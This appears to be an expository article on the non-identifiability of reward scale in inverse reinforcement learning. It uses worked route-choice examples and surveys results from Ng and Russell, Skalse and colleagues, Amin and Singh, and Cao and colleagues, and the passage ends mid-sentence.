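# Non-identifiability of reward scale in inverse reinforcement learning

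## Inferring a reward from behaviour and the question of its scale

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone wants from what they do. These methods infer a reward function, which assigns a number to every step the person might take, with higher numbers for steps they want more. Behaviour doesn't determine the scale of those numbers. If a reward function makes a commuter's usual route the best one available, so does the same function multiplied by ten, and watching the commuter for another year won't show which of the two is right. Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable when even unlimited data can't determine it. The missing scale doesn't matter for many uses of an inferred reward, but it does when a machine has to weigh one person's loss against another's.

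In *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, Russell (1998) posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour, partly to model humans and animals, whose rewards nobody can simply write down. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three ways to solve it. Economists study a closely related problem called dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) show in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the two fields independently developed much the same mathematics.

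### States, rewards and returns

Both fields describe a person's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions and the probabilities of each next state given the present state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. Route choice fits this description well. In the models that Tran, Bui and Mai review in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), the state is the traveller's current junction or street, the actions are the streets leading out of it, and the process ends when the traveller reaches the destination.

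The reward function R assigns a number R(s, a, s′) to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. (Some authors attach the number to the state alone, or to the state and the action.) The return of a course of events is the sum of its rewards, where each later step counts for less by a further factor of the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1:

return = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Suppose a commuter, Ana, can walk to work by a short route of two blocks or a long one of four. Every block has a reward of −1, and γ is 0.9. The short route has a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9, and the long one has a return of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 − 0.729, or about −3.44.

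A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function V gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The return is "expected" because both the policy and the world may be random; for example, the drawbridge is up on some mornings. If Ana tossed a coin to choose between her routes, the value of her front door would be the average of the two returns, about −2.67. The value of an action is the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state it leads to. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better from any state. With these numbers, Ana's optimal policy is to take the short route every day.

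### Running the problem backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function R from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a good policy. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the input as a Markov decision process without its reward, together with either the person's policy or a set of trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. The output is the reward function that best explains that policy or those trajectories. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms need the whole policy, while the third works from a finite set of trajectories, which is closer to what anyone has in practice.

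One reason to infer the reward rather than copy the policy is that a slight change in the surroundings can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies, a point Arora and Doshi credit to Russell. If Ana's usual street is shut, for example, a list of her habits gives no guidance, but her reward function still ranks the detours. The method also works on large datasets. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps project that estimated travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved the quality of its route recommendations by 16–24%. They know of no larger published application.

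Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how a person's reward relates to their policy, as AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains. The simplest assumption is that the policy is optimal. But if every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, so the all-zero reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell, who worked out exactly which rewards make a given policy optimal, called this degeneracy. Their remedy was to prefer rewards under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by a wide margin. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies the margin by ten, however, so the margin could grow without limit. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) mentions the fix, a cap on how large the rewards may be. The analyst picks the cap, so the size of the resulting numbers depends more on that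 choice than on the person observed.

### When two rewards give the same data

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for which reward functions a data source can distinguish. It models the source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data that a person with that reward would produce, in unlimited quantity. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), nobody can tell R₁ from R₂ using that source alone.

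Rewards that produce the same data form a set, and a learner can at best determine which set contains the true reward. These sets are conveniently described by the transformations that turn one member into another. Data identify a reward up to a given class of transformations if two rewards produce the same data exactly when a transformation in that class turns one into the other.

Suppose f reports only Ana's best route. A reward of −1 per block gives "short", and so does −10 per block. A reward of +1 per block, for someone who likes walking, gives "long". The best route therefore shows whether Ana likes walking or wants to hurry, but not whether her reward is −1 or −10 per block.

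Whether that matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues treat the intended use as a second function, g, and the ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that agree on f also agree on g. If g is the route a navigation app should suggest to Ana, the app can use either −1 or −10 per block, because both give the short route. If g is instead the return Ana loses when the short route closes, −1 gives a loss of about 1.54 and −10 gives about 15.4, even though both rewards fit the same data.

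Processing the same data more cleverly won't remove the ambiguity, because anything computed from f is at least as ambiguous as f, as Skalse and colleagues prove. The test also favours the learner, since it assumes unlimited data and a correct account of how the person's reward produces their behaviour. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations rarely fit the standard assumptions perfectly.

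### Three ways to read a thermometer

The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing the information they record. His terms help describe how much a set of numbers means.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers matters. Someone who dips a hand into three baths can number them 1, 2 and 3 from coldest to hottest, or 1, 2 and 50, and both sets give the same order. Stevens's own example was the hardness of minerals.

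Centigrade and Fahrenheit are interval scales, so both the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Converting between them requires a positive affine transformation, which multiplies by a positive number and adds a constant. This preserves comparisons between differences. Going from 10 to 20 degrees Centigrade is as big a step as going from 20 to 30, and the same steps in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 and from 68 to 86, are also equal. The conversion doesn't preserve statements like "twice as hot", since 20 is double 10 but 68 is not double 50.

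A ratio scale has a true zero and an arbitrary unit. For example, a temperature of 300 kelvin is twice a temperature of 150 kelvin, and the ratio is the same in any other unit that starts from absolute zero.

In decision theory, a utility is a number that measures how much a person wants an outcome. The richer kind of utility is an interval scale, which means its zero and unit are both arbitrary. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a person's utilities for holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally well be 0, ¾ and 1 or 1, 4 and 5. A loss is a difference between two utilities, so the arbitrary zero cancels. Stevens noted that, in the same way, calendar dates form an interval scale while the periods between them form a ratio scale. So it can make sense to say that losing one street would be twice as bad for Ana as losing another.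 The unit is still arbitrary, though, and may differ between two people. Similarly, if an unmarked thermometer in one house rises by 18 and one in another house rises by 10, both houses have warmed by the same amount if the first is in Fahrenheit and the second in Centigrade.

### Noisy choices

An optimal policy can mix two actions only when they tie exactly. Real people mix all the time, so most current methods assume that a person chooses better actions more often without always choosing the best. Two models of this recur in the literature, and they share a form:

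probability of action a in state s ∝ exp(value of a in s / λ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to": one divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number λ is the temperature, which has nothing to do with thermometers beyond a loan from physics. It measures how random a person's choices are for a given difference in value. When λ is very high the person is close to picking blindly, and when it is very low they nearly always take the best action. Many papers write β for the inverse, 1/λ. (Rawat and Rust, like many economists, use β for the discount rate, which is a trap for anyone reading across the two fields.)

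The models differ in how they compute the value. A Boltzmann-rational policy uses the value each action would have if all later choices were optimal, even though the model assumes the person sometimes chooses suboptimally. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this model in a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

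An entropy-regularised policy, also called a maximum causal entropy policy, maximises return plus λ times the entropy of its own choices, entropy being a standard measure of randomness. Its action values allow for noise at later steps as well. Writing Q(s, a) for the value of action a in state s, they satisfy

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ R(s, a, s′) + γ λ log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′) / λ) ]

where the sum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. The logarithm of that sum acts as a softened maximum, in the place where a Boltzmann-rational policy has the value of the best next action.

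Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually treat "noise" not as error but as the effect of things the observer can't see, such as an errand or a sore knee, which the person takes into account in choosing the best action. The choices look random to the observer and can follow the same formula.

### One person, then two

Suppose first that a machine serves Ana alone. Multiplying each of her rewards by ten multiplies the expected return of every policy by ten, so the best policy is still the best and a planner would make the same choices with either reward. The effect of adding a constant to each reward depends on whether the process ends. In a process that never ends, it shifts every policy's value equally. In a walk that stops on arrival, a positive constant favours longer walks, and adding 2 to the reward for every block makes Ana's long route the better one. Skalse and colleagues find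 that for most sources of data, the remaining ambiguity in the reward is harmless if the aim is to compute an optimal policy in the same environment.

Scale can matter even here if the designer combines Ana's reward with a quantity from another source, such as another person's reward or a penalty of 2 each time the machine interrupts her with a question. Whether 2 is a large penalty depends on the unit of her reward.

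Suppose a robot has to block one of two streets for the day. One is Ana's short route to work and the other is Ben's, and whoever loses the short route must take a longer one. The robot has observed that, when free to choose, Ana takes her short route 88% of the time and Ben takes his 73% of the time. Whose loss would be larger?

The natural procedure, which appears in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), is to estimate each person's reward separately by inverse reinforcement learning, combine the estimates and plan for the combination. For example, if the estimates imply that Ana would lose 3 if her street were blocked and Ben would lose 4 if his were, a robot that minimises total loss blocks Ana's street. Multiplying Ana's reward by ten leaves her best plan unchanged but raises her loss to 30, so the robot blocks Ben's street instead. In the terms of Skalse and colleagues, the data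 are the two people's best plans and the use is the choice of street, which here depends on a difference in reward that the data do not reveal. Whether the noise in Ana's and Ben's choices can fix the relative scale of their rewards depends on what the robot may assume about each person's temperature.

Even identical preferences wouldn't give two people's utilities a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people who rank three holidays the same way, with Cardiff first, and agree on every gamble between them. One may still love the idea of going to Cardiff while the other considers it only the least bad option.

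Some decisions about groups don't require a common unit. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Danish car taxes that inferred car owners' preferences and predicted that a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on petrol could leave most citizens better off. To count how many people are better off, it is enough to know who gains and who loses. With Ana and Ben, the count is tied at one each whichever street the robot blocks. To choose by the size of the losses, the robot needs unit comparability, the assumption that a gain of one means the same amount for every person.

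## What perfectly optimal behaviour leaves undetermined

Suppose an observer knows what a person does in every state and that the person never makes a mistake. A theorem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gives every reward function that fits such a policy. Ng and Russell assume that the reward depends only on the state, so R is a list with one number for each state. They also assume that the person takes the same action, a1, in every state. This loses no generality, because one can relabel the actions in each state so that the chosen one is always a1.

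### One action that is always best

For each action a, let P_a be a table whose row for state s lists the probability of each next state when the person takes a in s. Multiplying P_a by a list of values V gives, for every state, the expected value of the next one. If the person always takes a1, the value of a state is its reward plus γ times the expected value of what follows:

V = R + γP_a1 V

Solving for V gives

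V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector it multiplies unchanged. The inverse of I − γP_a1 exists whenever γ is below 1, and equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …. Multiplying the reward vector by this inverse therefore gives the discounted sum of the current reward and the expected reward at each later step.

A policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it pays. Someone who takes another action a once, and then goes back to a1 for good, gets R + γP_a V. Someone who sticks to a1 gets R + γP_a1 V. The R cancels because it depends on the state and not on the action, and γ cancels too. What remains is P_a1 V ≥ P_a V in every state, the form in which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, leaves the proof. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition. For every other action a,

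(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 in every entry

In other words, a1 must lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as those that any other action leads to.

The smallest useful case has two states. Suppose that every hour Ben can go to the park (state 1) or the library (state 2) from wherever he is. Action a1 takes him to the library and a2 to the park. He always picks the library. The value of being in the library is then R(2)/(1 − γ), and the value of being in the park is R(1) + γR(2)/(1 − γ), since he leaves after an hour. The difference is R(2) − R(1), so his behaviour is optimal exactly when R(2) ≥ R(1). The rewards (0, 1), (0, 100) and (−3, 7) all satisfy this condition. If the library closed and Ben had to stay in the park, he would lose 1 unit of reward an hour under the first, 100 under the second and 10 under the third.

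### The cone of solutions

Each entry of the condition requires some weighted sum of the rewards to be at least zero. Multiplying R by a positive constant such as 10 multiplies each sum by the same constant and doesn't change its sign, so if R is a solution, 10R is too. Adding two solutions gives another solution, and the all-zero reward is a solution because it makes every sum zero. The solutions therefore form a convex cone.

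Constant rewards also satisfy the condition. If every state has reward c, every state has value c/(1 − γ), so it makes no difference where an action leads. A constant therefore contributes zero to the left-hand side of the condition, and adding any constant, positive or negative, to a solution gives another solution. In Ben's case the cone is a half-plane, consisting of the line R(1) = R(2) and everything on one side of it.

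With only two states, optimal behaviour leaves almost nothing undetermined except the reward's scale and an additive constant. Any reward with R(2) above R(1) can be turned into any other such reward by a positive affine transformation, and the only other solutions are ties. This doesn't hold with more states. If Ben can also go to a café, and the park, café and library are states 1, 2 and 3, he still always goes to the library as long as R(3) is at least R(1) and at least R(2). The rewards (0, 1, 2), (0, 1.99, 2) and (1, 0, 2) all fit his behaviour, but none can be turned into another by scaling and adding a constant.

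Fixing the unit of Ben's reward would not remove the ambiguity. If we rescaled his rewards so that the gap between his worst and best places was 1, and the library closed so that he went to the next best place, he would lose 0.5 an hour under (0, 1, 2) and 0.005 under (0, 1.99, 2). We can't tell these apart by watching him go to the library every day, because he never has to choose between the places he likes less.

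### What the linear program adds

To pick one reward out of the cone, Ng and Russell turned their preference for a wide margin into a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Besides the cap on the rewards, it includes a penalty that favours small ones, as The Gradient describes. It maximises

sum over states of [expected next value under a1 − expected next value under the best other action] − κ × sum over states of |R(s)|

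subject to the optimality condition and to every R(s) lying between −R_max and R_max. The analyst chooses both R_max and κ. (Most authors write λ for this coefficient, which has nothing to do with temperature.) According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), the penalty is for analysts who want a sparse reward, one with many zeros.

Doubling R doubles both the margin and the penalty, so it doubles the score. If any reward in the cone has a positive score, the program's solution is a reward scaled up until one of its entries reaches R_max. Otherwise, the solution is the all-zero reward. Ignoring exact ties, these are the only possible outcomes, and the person's behaviour doesn't determine the size of the numbers in either case.

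In Ben's case, with two places, the score is 2[R(2) − R(1)] − κ(|R(1)| + |R(2)|). When κ is below 2, the program returns (−R_max, R_max). An analyst who sets R_max at 1 concludes that the library is worth 2 more than the park, and an analyst who sets it at 100 concludes that it is worth 200 more. When κ is above 2, the program returns (0, 0) for both analysts, and they conclude that Ben is indifferent between the two places.

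The penalty also affects the shape of the reward. With three places, the program returns (−R_max, −R_max, R_max) if κ is below 1.5 and (0, 0, R_max) if κ is between 1.5 and 3. Raising κ from 1 to 2 therefore halves Ben's estimated loss from a closed library. Both answers give the park and the café the same reward only because this makes the library stand out most; there is no evidence that Ben values them equally.

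The same settings can give different results for two people who make the same choices. Suppose Ana also chooses between the park and the library and always sets out for the library, but her bus is so unreliable that she reaches the place she chose only 60% of the time and otherwise ends up at the other one. Her choice of action then matters less, so the margin in her score shrinks from 2[R(2) − R(1)] to 0.4[R(2) − R(1)]. With κ at 1 for both people, Ben gets (−R_max, R_max) and Ana gets (0, 0). A robot that added these two estimates together would give Ana's preference no weight because her bus is unreliable.

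The program can still pick some reward that reproduces the observed policy, but it is a mistake to read the sizes of its outputs as measurements.

### Shifting reward along a path

If the reward can depend on the whole step, R(s, a, s′), there is another way to change it without changing what is optimal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, approached it as an engineering problem. Designers often add bonus rewards to help a learning program find its goal, but a badly chosen bonus changes which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in slides named after that paper, quotes a 1998 bicycle experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but forgot to penalise driving away from it. The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20–50 metres.

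The safe kind of bonus charges for the way back. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is safe, write down the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the discounting that each receives as part of the return:

first step: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)

second step: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

third step: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

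The first term of each line cancels the second term of the next. After n steps only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀) survives. In an endless process γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing, since γ is below 1 and Φ takes only finitely many values. In a process that stops, the definition sets Φ to 0 at the final state, which has the same effect. Either way,

shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The return of every path from a given start changes by the same amount. The expected return of every policy from that start therefore changes by that amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen notes that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

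The table shows how different two such rewards can look for Ana's walk to work. The first row has her original reward of −1 a block, with γ still at 0.9. The second row uses a potential of 10 at the corner halfway along the short route and 0 everywhere else. The third uses the optimal value of each state as the potential, which Klassen recommends for speeding up learning.

| Potential | Short route, block by block | Return | Long route, block by block | Return |
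|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1, −1 | −1.9 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −3.44 |
| 10 at the short route's corner | 8, −11 | −1.9 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | −3.44 |
| Optimal value of each state | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.54, 0, 0, 0 | −1.54 |

The first row looks like someone who mildly dislikes walking, the second like someone who loves the first block and detests the next, and the third like someone who doesn't mind walking but is penalized for turning onto the wrong street. All three take the short route, and each would lose 1.54, measured from the front door, if that route closed.

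### Adding a constant

Adding the same number c to every reward is a special case of shaping, provided that the process never ends. Take Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) for every state. Then

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) = (1 − γ) × c/(1 − γ) = c

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step raises every return by c/(1 − γ), the sum of the infinite series c + γc + γ²c + ….

If the process can end, this potential breaks the rule that Φ is 0 at the final state, and the argument fails. The constant then adds c + γc + …, with one term for each step of the journey. With c = 2, Ana's short route gains 3.8 and her long one gains about 6.88, so the long route becomes the better one. If every possible journey had the same number of steps, the constant would add the same amount to each and leave their ranking unchanged.

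Keeping the potential at −20 until Ana arrives and setting it to 0 at her destination makes the added constant harmless. Shaping then adds 2 on every block except the last, where it adds 20. The discounted return of both routes rises by exactly 20, as if she kept collecting 2 a step forever after arriving. Whether an added constant is harmless therefore depends on whether the analyst models the destination as the end of the process or as a state where the person stays forever and keeps receiving reward.

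### More freedom than scaling and shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless one assumes something more about the environment, any change to a reward other than positive scaling and shaping may lead to a suboptimal policy. The converse concerns changes that preserve optimality in every environment, but an observer has usually watched the person in just one, where many other changes preserve it too. Optimal behaviour therefore determines less about the reward than people often claim when they say that behaviour identifies it up to positive affine transformation and shaping.

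Ben's three places show that shaping doesn't account for all the ambiguity. His moves are optimal under both (0, 1, 2) and (0, 1.99, 2), so they don't determine which is the true reward. He can get from any place to any other, so a shaping bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) would depend on where he goes next unless Φ were the same everywhere. If the reward depends only on the present state, shaping can therefore only add a constant, and these two rewards differ by more than a constant.

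Skalse and colleagues worked out the full extent of the freedom in their Theorem 3.2. An optimal policy determines the reward up to what they call optimality-preserving transformations. A reward R₂ comes from R₁ by such a transformation if one can find a number Ψ(s) for each state such that

expected value of [R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

for every state and action, with equality exactly when a is optimal under R₁. The definition doubles as a recipe for making rival rewards:

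1. Choose Ψ(s) for each state, however you like.
2. Give each optimal action an expected reward of Ψ(s) minus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state.
3. Give every other action any expected reward lower than that.

Every state has at least one optimal action, so Ψ(s) is the maximum of the left-hand side over the actions in state s. This is the Bellman equation for R₂, and its only solution is the optimal value function for R₂, so Ψ must be that function. The optimal actions under R₂ are therefore the ones that reach equality, which are the optimal actions under R₁. Conversely, if two rewards have the same optimal actions, the optimal value function of the second serves as Ψ.

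Choosing Ψ gives the same freedom as choosing a potential. The last step adds a freedom that scaling and shaping do not. Multiplying a reward by ten makes the loss from every mistake ten times as large, but the recipe lets one reset the loss from each mistake separately. Ana's loss from turning onto the long route can change from 1.54 to 0.001 or 1,000, while her loss from another mistake she never makes stays the same. So her behaviour leaves undetermined the ratio between two of her losses, as well as their unit. A robot deciding which street to block can infer from Ana's perfect record that she would lose something if it blocked her short route, but not how much.

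The theorem assumes that the person takes every optimal action at least some of the time. Any action they never take must then be strictly worse, which normally rules out the all-zero reward. Skalse and colleagues concede that this assumption may be a strong one. Without it, an action the person never takes can be as good as the ones they do take, so the zero reward is possible again. The same is true of Ng and Russell's condition, which requires only that the chosen actions be at least as good as the alternatives.

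An observer who has only recordings of journeys, and not the whole policy, learns even less. An optimal traveller never goes down most of the streets in a city, so the rewards there can be almost anything, provided that they don't make it worthwhile to leave the usual route. The journeys of a perfect decision-maker are close to the least informative of the data sources that Skalse and colleagues compare. Someone who occasionally makes mistakes reveals more, because the frequency of a mistake can indicate how much reward it loses.

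### Rewards that depend on luck

Ng and Russell's analysis covers rewards that depend only on the state. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there is a further ambiguity when the reward can also depend on the next state. When an action has several possible results, only the average reward over those results affects what is optimal. Lowering the reward for one result and raising it for another doesn't change the person's behaviour if the average stays the same. Skalse and colleagues call this S′-redistribution in their earlier paper, after the symbol for the next state.

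Suppose Ana's route to work crosses a drawbridge that is down on 80% of mornings. A reward of −1 when it is down and −6 when it is up averages −2, as does a flat −2 every morning. The first describes someone who minds waiting and the second someone who doesn't, but both people would set out for the bridge on exactly the same occasions. A reward of −70 when the bridge is down and 270 when it is up also averages −2, and no amount of data on Ana's optimal choices can rule it out. If an outcome never happens, its reward can take any value.

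This matters when the environment changes. If the council starts keeping the bridge up on half of all mornings, the average reward for heading to the bridge becomes −3.5 under the first version, −2 under the second and 100 under the third. Skalse and colleagues prove that the same problem arises wherever the transition probabilities in the new environment differ from the old ones. For any average, some reward fits the old data perfectly and gives that average in the new environment. There is therefore less reason to expect an inferred reward to still apply when the environment changes.

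An analyst can remove this ambiguity by assuming that the reward depends only on the state, or on the state and action, but that assumption may be false. The analyst can always add states, such as "standing at a raised bridge", so that a state-only reward can describe how Ana feels about waiting, but learning the reward in those states requires data about them.

### Watching the same person in other environments

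Observing the person in a different environment can resolve some of these ambiguities, but not the scale of the reward, which has no effect on optimal behaviour in any environment. A redistributed reward becomes detectable once the probabilities of outcomes change, and a resized gap may become detectable once the person has a different set of options. For instance, if the library shuts for a week, Ben's choice between the park and the café shows which of them he prefers.

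In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how much ambiguity about the reward can be removed by choosing the environments. For rewards that depend only on the state, they distinguish experimental unidentifiability, which a different environment could resolve, from representational unidentifiability, which remains in every environment. The latter comes from scaling, added constants and the constant reward, under which all behaviour is optimal.

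In their cleanest result, the experimenter has complete control over where each action leads. The first stage finds the best and worst states. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the person either stay in one for good or switch to its partner. Each choice shows which of the two has the higher reward. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, so it halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, seven experiments are enough to find the best, and seven more find the worst.

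In the second stage, the person in each remaining state s chooses between two actions. One keeps them in s for ever. The other is a gamble that puts them in the worst state for ever with probability α and in the best state for ever with probability 1 − α. By raising and lowering α, the experimenter finds the point at which the person switches, and at that point

R(s) = α × worst reward + (1 − α) × best reward

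Each experiment halves the range of possible switching points for every state at once, so seven more locate each point to within 0.01. This is enough to tell how Ben values the café. If his true reward is (0, 1, 2), he takes the gamble whenever the chance of ending up in the park is below 50%. If it is (0, 1.99, 2), he takes it only when that chance is below 0.5%.

Nobody can rearrange a person's world like this, and Amin and Singh themselves call the idea unrealistic. They also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a maze, and who chooses each maze to rule out as many of the remaining candidate reward functions as possible. In their simulations, one square of a 10-by-10 grid had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. Part of the task was to work out that the smaller rewards were a tenth of the largest. An experimenter can infer such ratios from distances.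 If a person walks 4 steps to settle at a smaller reward when the larger one is 11 steps away, and nothing else in the maze has value, the smaller reward must be at least γ⁷ times the larger, or about 48% of it if γ is 0.9. This inference requires knowing γ, and both kinds of experiment require a person who never errs and whose rewards stay the same when the experimenter changes the environment.

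Even an experimenter who can choose every environment cannot determine a reward's scale or additive constant from optimal behaviour. Amin and Singh prove that two state-only rewards produce the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when subtracting each reward's lowest value and dividing by its range makes them identical. Their example is (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). A constant reward is also consistent with the behaviour seen in any experiment, so they require an algorithm to succeed only for people whose reward is not constant.

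They consider this remaining ambiguity superficial, like the choice between stating a reward in dollars or in cents. That seems right for one person. The comparison fails for two people because we know a dollar is 100 cents, but no experiment of this kind gives the exchange rate between Ana's unit and Ben's.

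## Noisy choices reveal only the ratio of reward to temperature

People make serious mistakes less often than trivial ones. How often a person makes a mistake is therefore evidence of how much reward it loses, but only relative to how noisy the person's choices are.

### Mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise

Ana takes her short route on 88% of mornings and the long one on the other 12%. In both of the standard models of noisy choice, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value of the action / λ). The ratio of the two probabilities therefore depends only on the gap between the two values:

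0.88 / 0.12 = exp(gap / λ)

Taking natural logarithms gives gap / λ = log 7.33, or about 2. (The two models agree about Ana because she has nothing left to decide once she has picked a route.)

If every block has a reward of −1, the gap is 1.54, so λ must be about 0.77. Suppose roadworks then lengthen the long route from four blocks to six. The gap grows to 2.79, and the model predicts that Ana will take the short route on 97% of mornings. Her temperature hasn't changed, but she takes the long route less often because its total reward is now lower.

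Noisy choices also reveal the ratio between two of a person's losses, which perfect choices don't reveal. When Ben always went to the library, an observer couldn't tell whether his rewards for the park, the café and the library were (0, 1, 2) or (0, 1.99, 2). When his choices are noisy, with λ at 1 and γ at 0.9, he spends about 26% of his hours in the café under the first reward and 46% under the second. The observer can tell the two rewards apart without knowing λ, because at any temperature the log of the library-to-café ratio is half the log of the library-to-park ratio under the first reward and a two-hundredth of it under the second.

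*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) points out that a noisy person takes every action with some positive probability, so if the person can get from any state to any other, a long enough record will include every action in every state. As the record grows, the share of times the person takes each action in a given state converges to that action's probability under the true policy.

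### From a policy back to a reward

Cao and colleagues worked out which rewards fit a given noisy policy exactly. They assume an entropy-regularised person whose reward R(s, a) depends on the state and the action. Write π(a|s) for the probability of action a in state s, and let

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / λ)

where the sum runs over the actions. This V is the value of the state to someone who follows the policy, including the bonus for randomness. The probability of an action is exp(Q(s, a) / λ) divided by the total, and the total is exp(V(s) / λ), so

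λ log π(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The value of an action, Q(s, a), is R(s, a) plus γ times the expected V of the next state. Substituting that and rearranging gives

R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(next state)]

The observer can estimate the first term from behaviour but cannot observe V directly. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that behaviour does not constrain V, because replacing V with any function v of the states gives a reward that still produces exactly the observed policy.

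To check this, pick any v and define R by the formula. If v were the value function, the value of action a would be R(s, a) + γE[v(next state)], which simplifies to λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Putting these action values into the definition of V gives v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s), which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. So v satisfies the equation that defines the value function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) gives a short proof that this equation has only one solution. Passing any two candidates through the equation reduces the distance between them to at most γ times what it was. Solutions don't change when passed through the equation, so the distance between any two of them must be zero. Hence v is the value function, and the policy is the observed one.

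Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy provides k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, because the last follows from the others. That leaves n unknowns, one for each state. Changing v amounts to potential-based shaping.

The simplest choice is v = 0 everywhere, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). At λ = 1, Ana then gets −0.13 for setting off on the short route, −2.12 for setting off on the long one and 0 for the remaining blocks. This isn't a plausible description of how she feels about walking, but it gives the right difference in expected return between any two policies in the same environment, because shaping changes the value of every policy from a given start by the same amount. The differences are in units of λ, and the true reward remains unknown. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning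 and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) uses the log of the policy as a "pseudo-reward" for this reason.

### What a second environment adds

The function v is unknown because a choice reflects both the reward a person gets now and the rewards they expect later. Suppose Ben chooses each hour between the library and the park, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, and picks the library 86% of the time. He might get a reward of 1.8 as soon as he chooses the library, or a reward of 2 for each hour he spends there, which arrives one step later. The later reward is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 when he chooses, so both explanations fit his choices equally well.

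If Ben had the same reward but a discount rate of 0.5, the immediate 1.8 would still be worth 1.8, so he would still choose the library 86% of the time. The delayed 2 would be worth only 1, so he would choose it 73% of the time.

Cao and colleagues' Theorem 2 generalises this. Suppose an observer sees two policies for the same reward, from two people or from one person in two environments, under different discount rates or transition probabilities. For each policy, Theorem 1 gives a formula for R(s, a) with its own unknown function of states. The two formulas must agree for every state and action, which gives nk linear equations in 2n unknowns. If the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to an added constant, and Cao and colleagues call the pair "value-distinguishing". If the environments are nearly alike, the equations may have a single solution in principle,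 but small errors in the estimated frequencies can produce large errors in the reward.

A deadline can replace the second environment. As it approaches, future rewards matter less, and the resulting changes in the person's choices help separate immediate rewards from later ones. Cao and colleagues prove that, under conditions on how freely the person can move between states, choices made under a deadline also determine the reward up to a constant if the observer knows what the person receives at the end.

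Amin and Singh's experiments on people who never err left both the constant and the scale undetermined. Cao and colleagues can determine the scale because they assume from the start that the observer knows the temperature λ, and their Theorem 2 uses the same λ in both environments. They attribute the contrast with Amin and Singh to entropy regularisation, which makes it sound as though noise reveals the scale. Their abstract also describes the reward as recoverable up to a constant without mentioning the temperature, and Rawat and Rust's summary does much the same, so readers who rely on either will misunderstand what behaviour reveals.

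Wrongly assuming that λ stays the same can lead an observer to mistake what Ben is rewarded for, as well as how much. Suppose Ben gets 1.8 for choosing the library, but whatever lowered his discount rate to 0.5 also raised his temperature from 1 to 1.8. He now chooses the library 73% of the time, since 1.8 / 1.8 = 1. An observer who assumes that λ is still 1 will conclude that he gets 2 for each hour spent there, rather than 1.8 for choosing it.

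### Scaling the reward and the temperature together

Multiplying both the reward and λ by the same positive number c multiplies everything that an entropy-regularised person maximises by c, so their best policy stays the same. The equation for the action values shows this step by step. Start from

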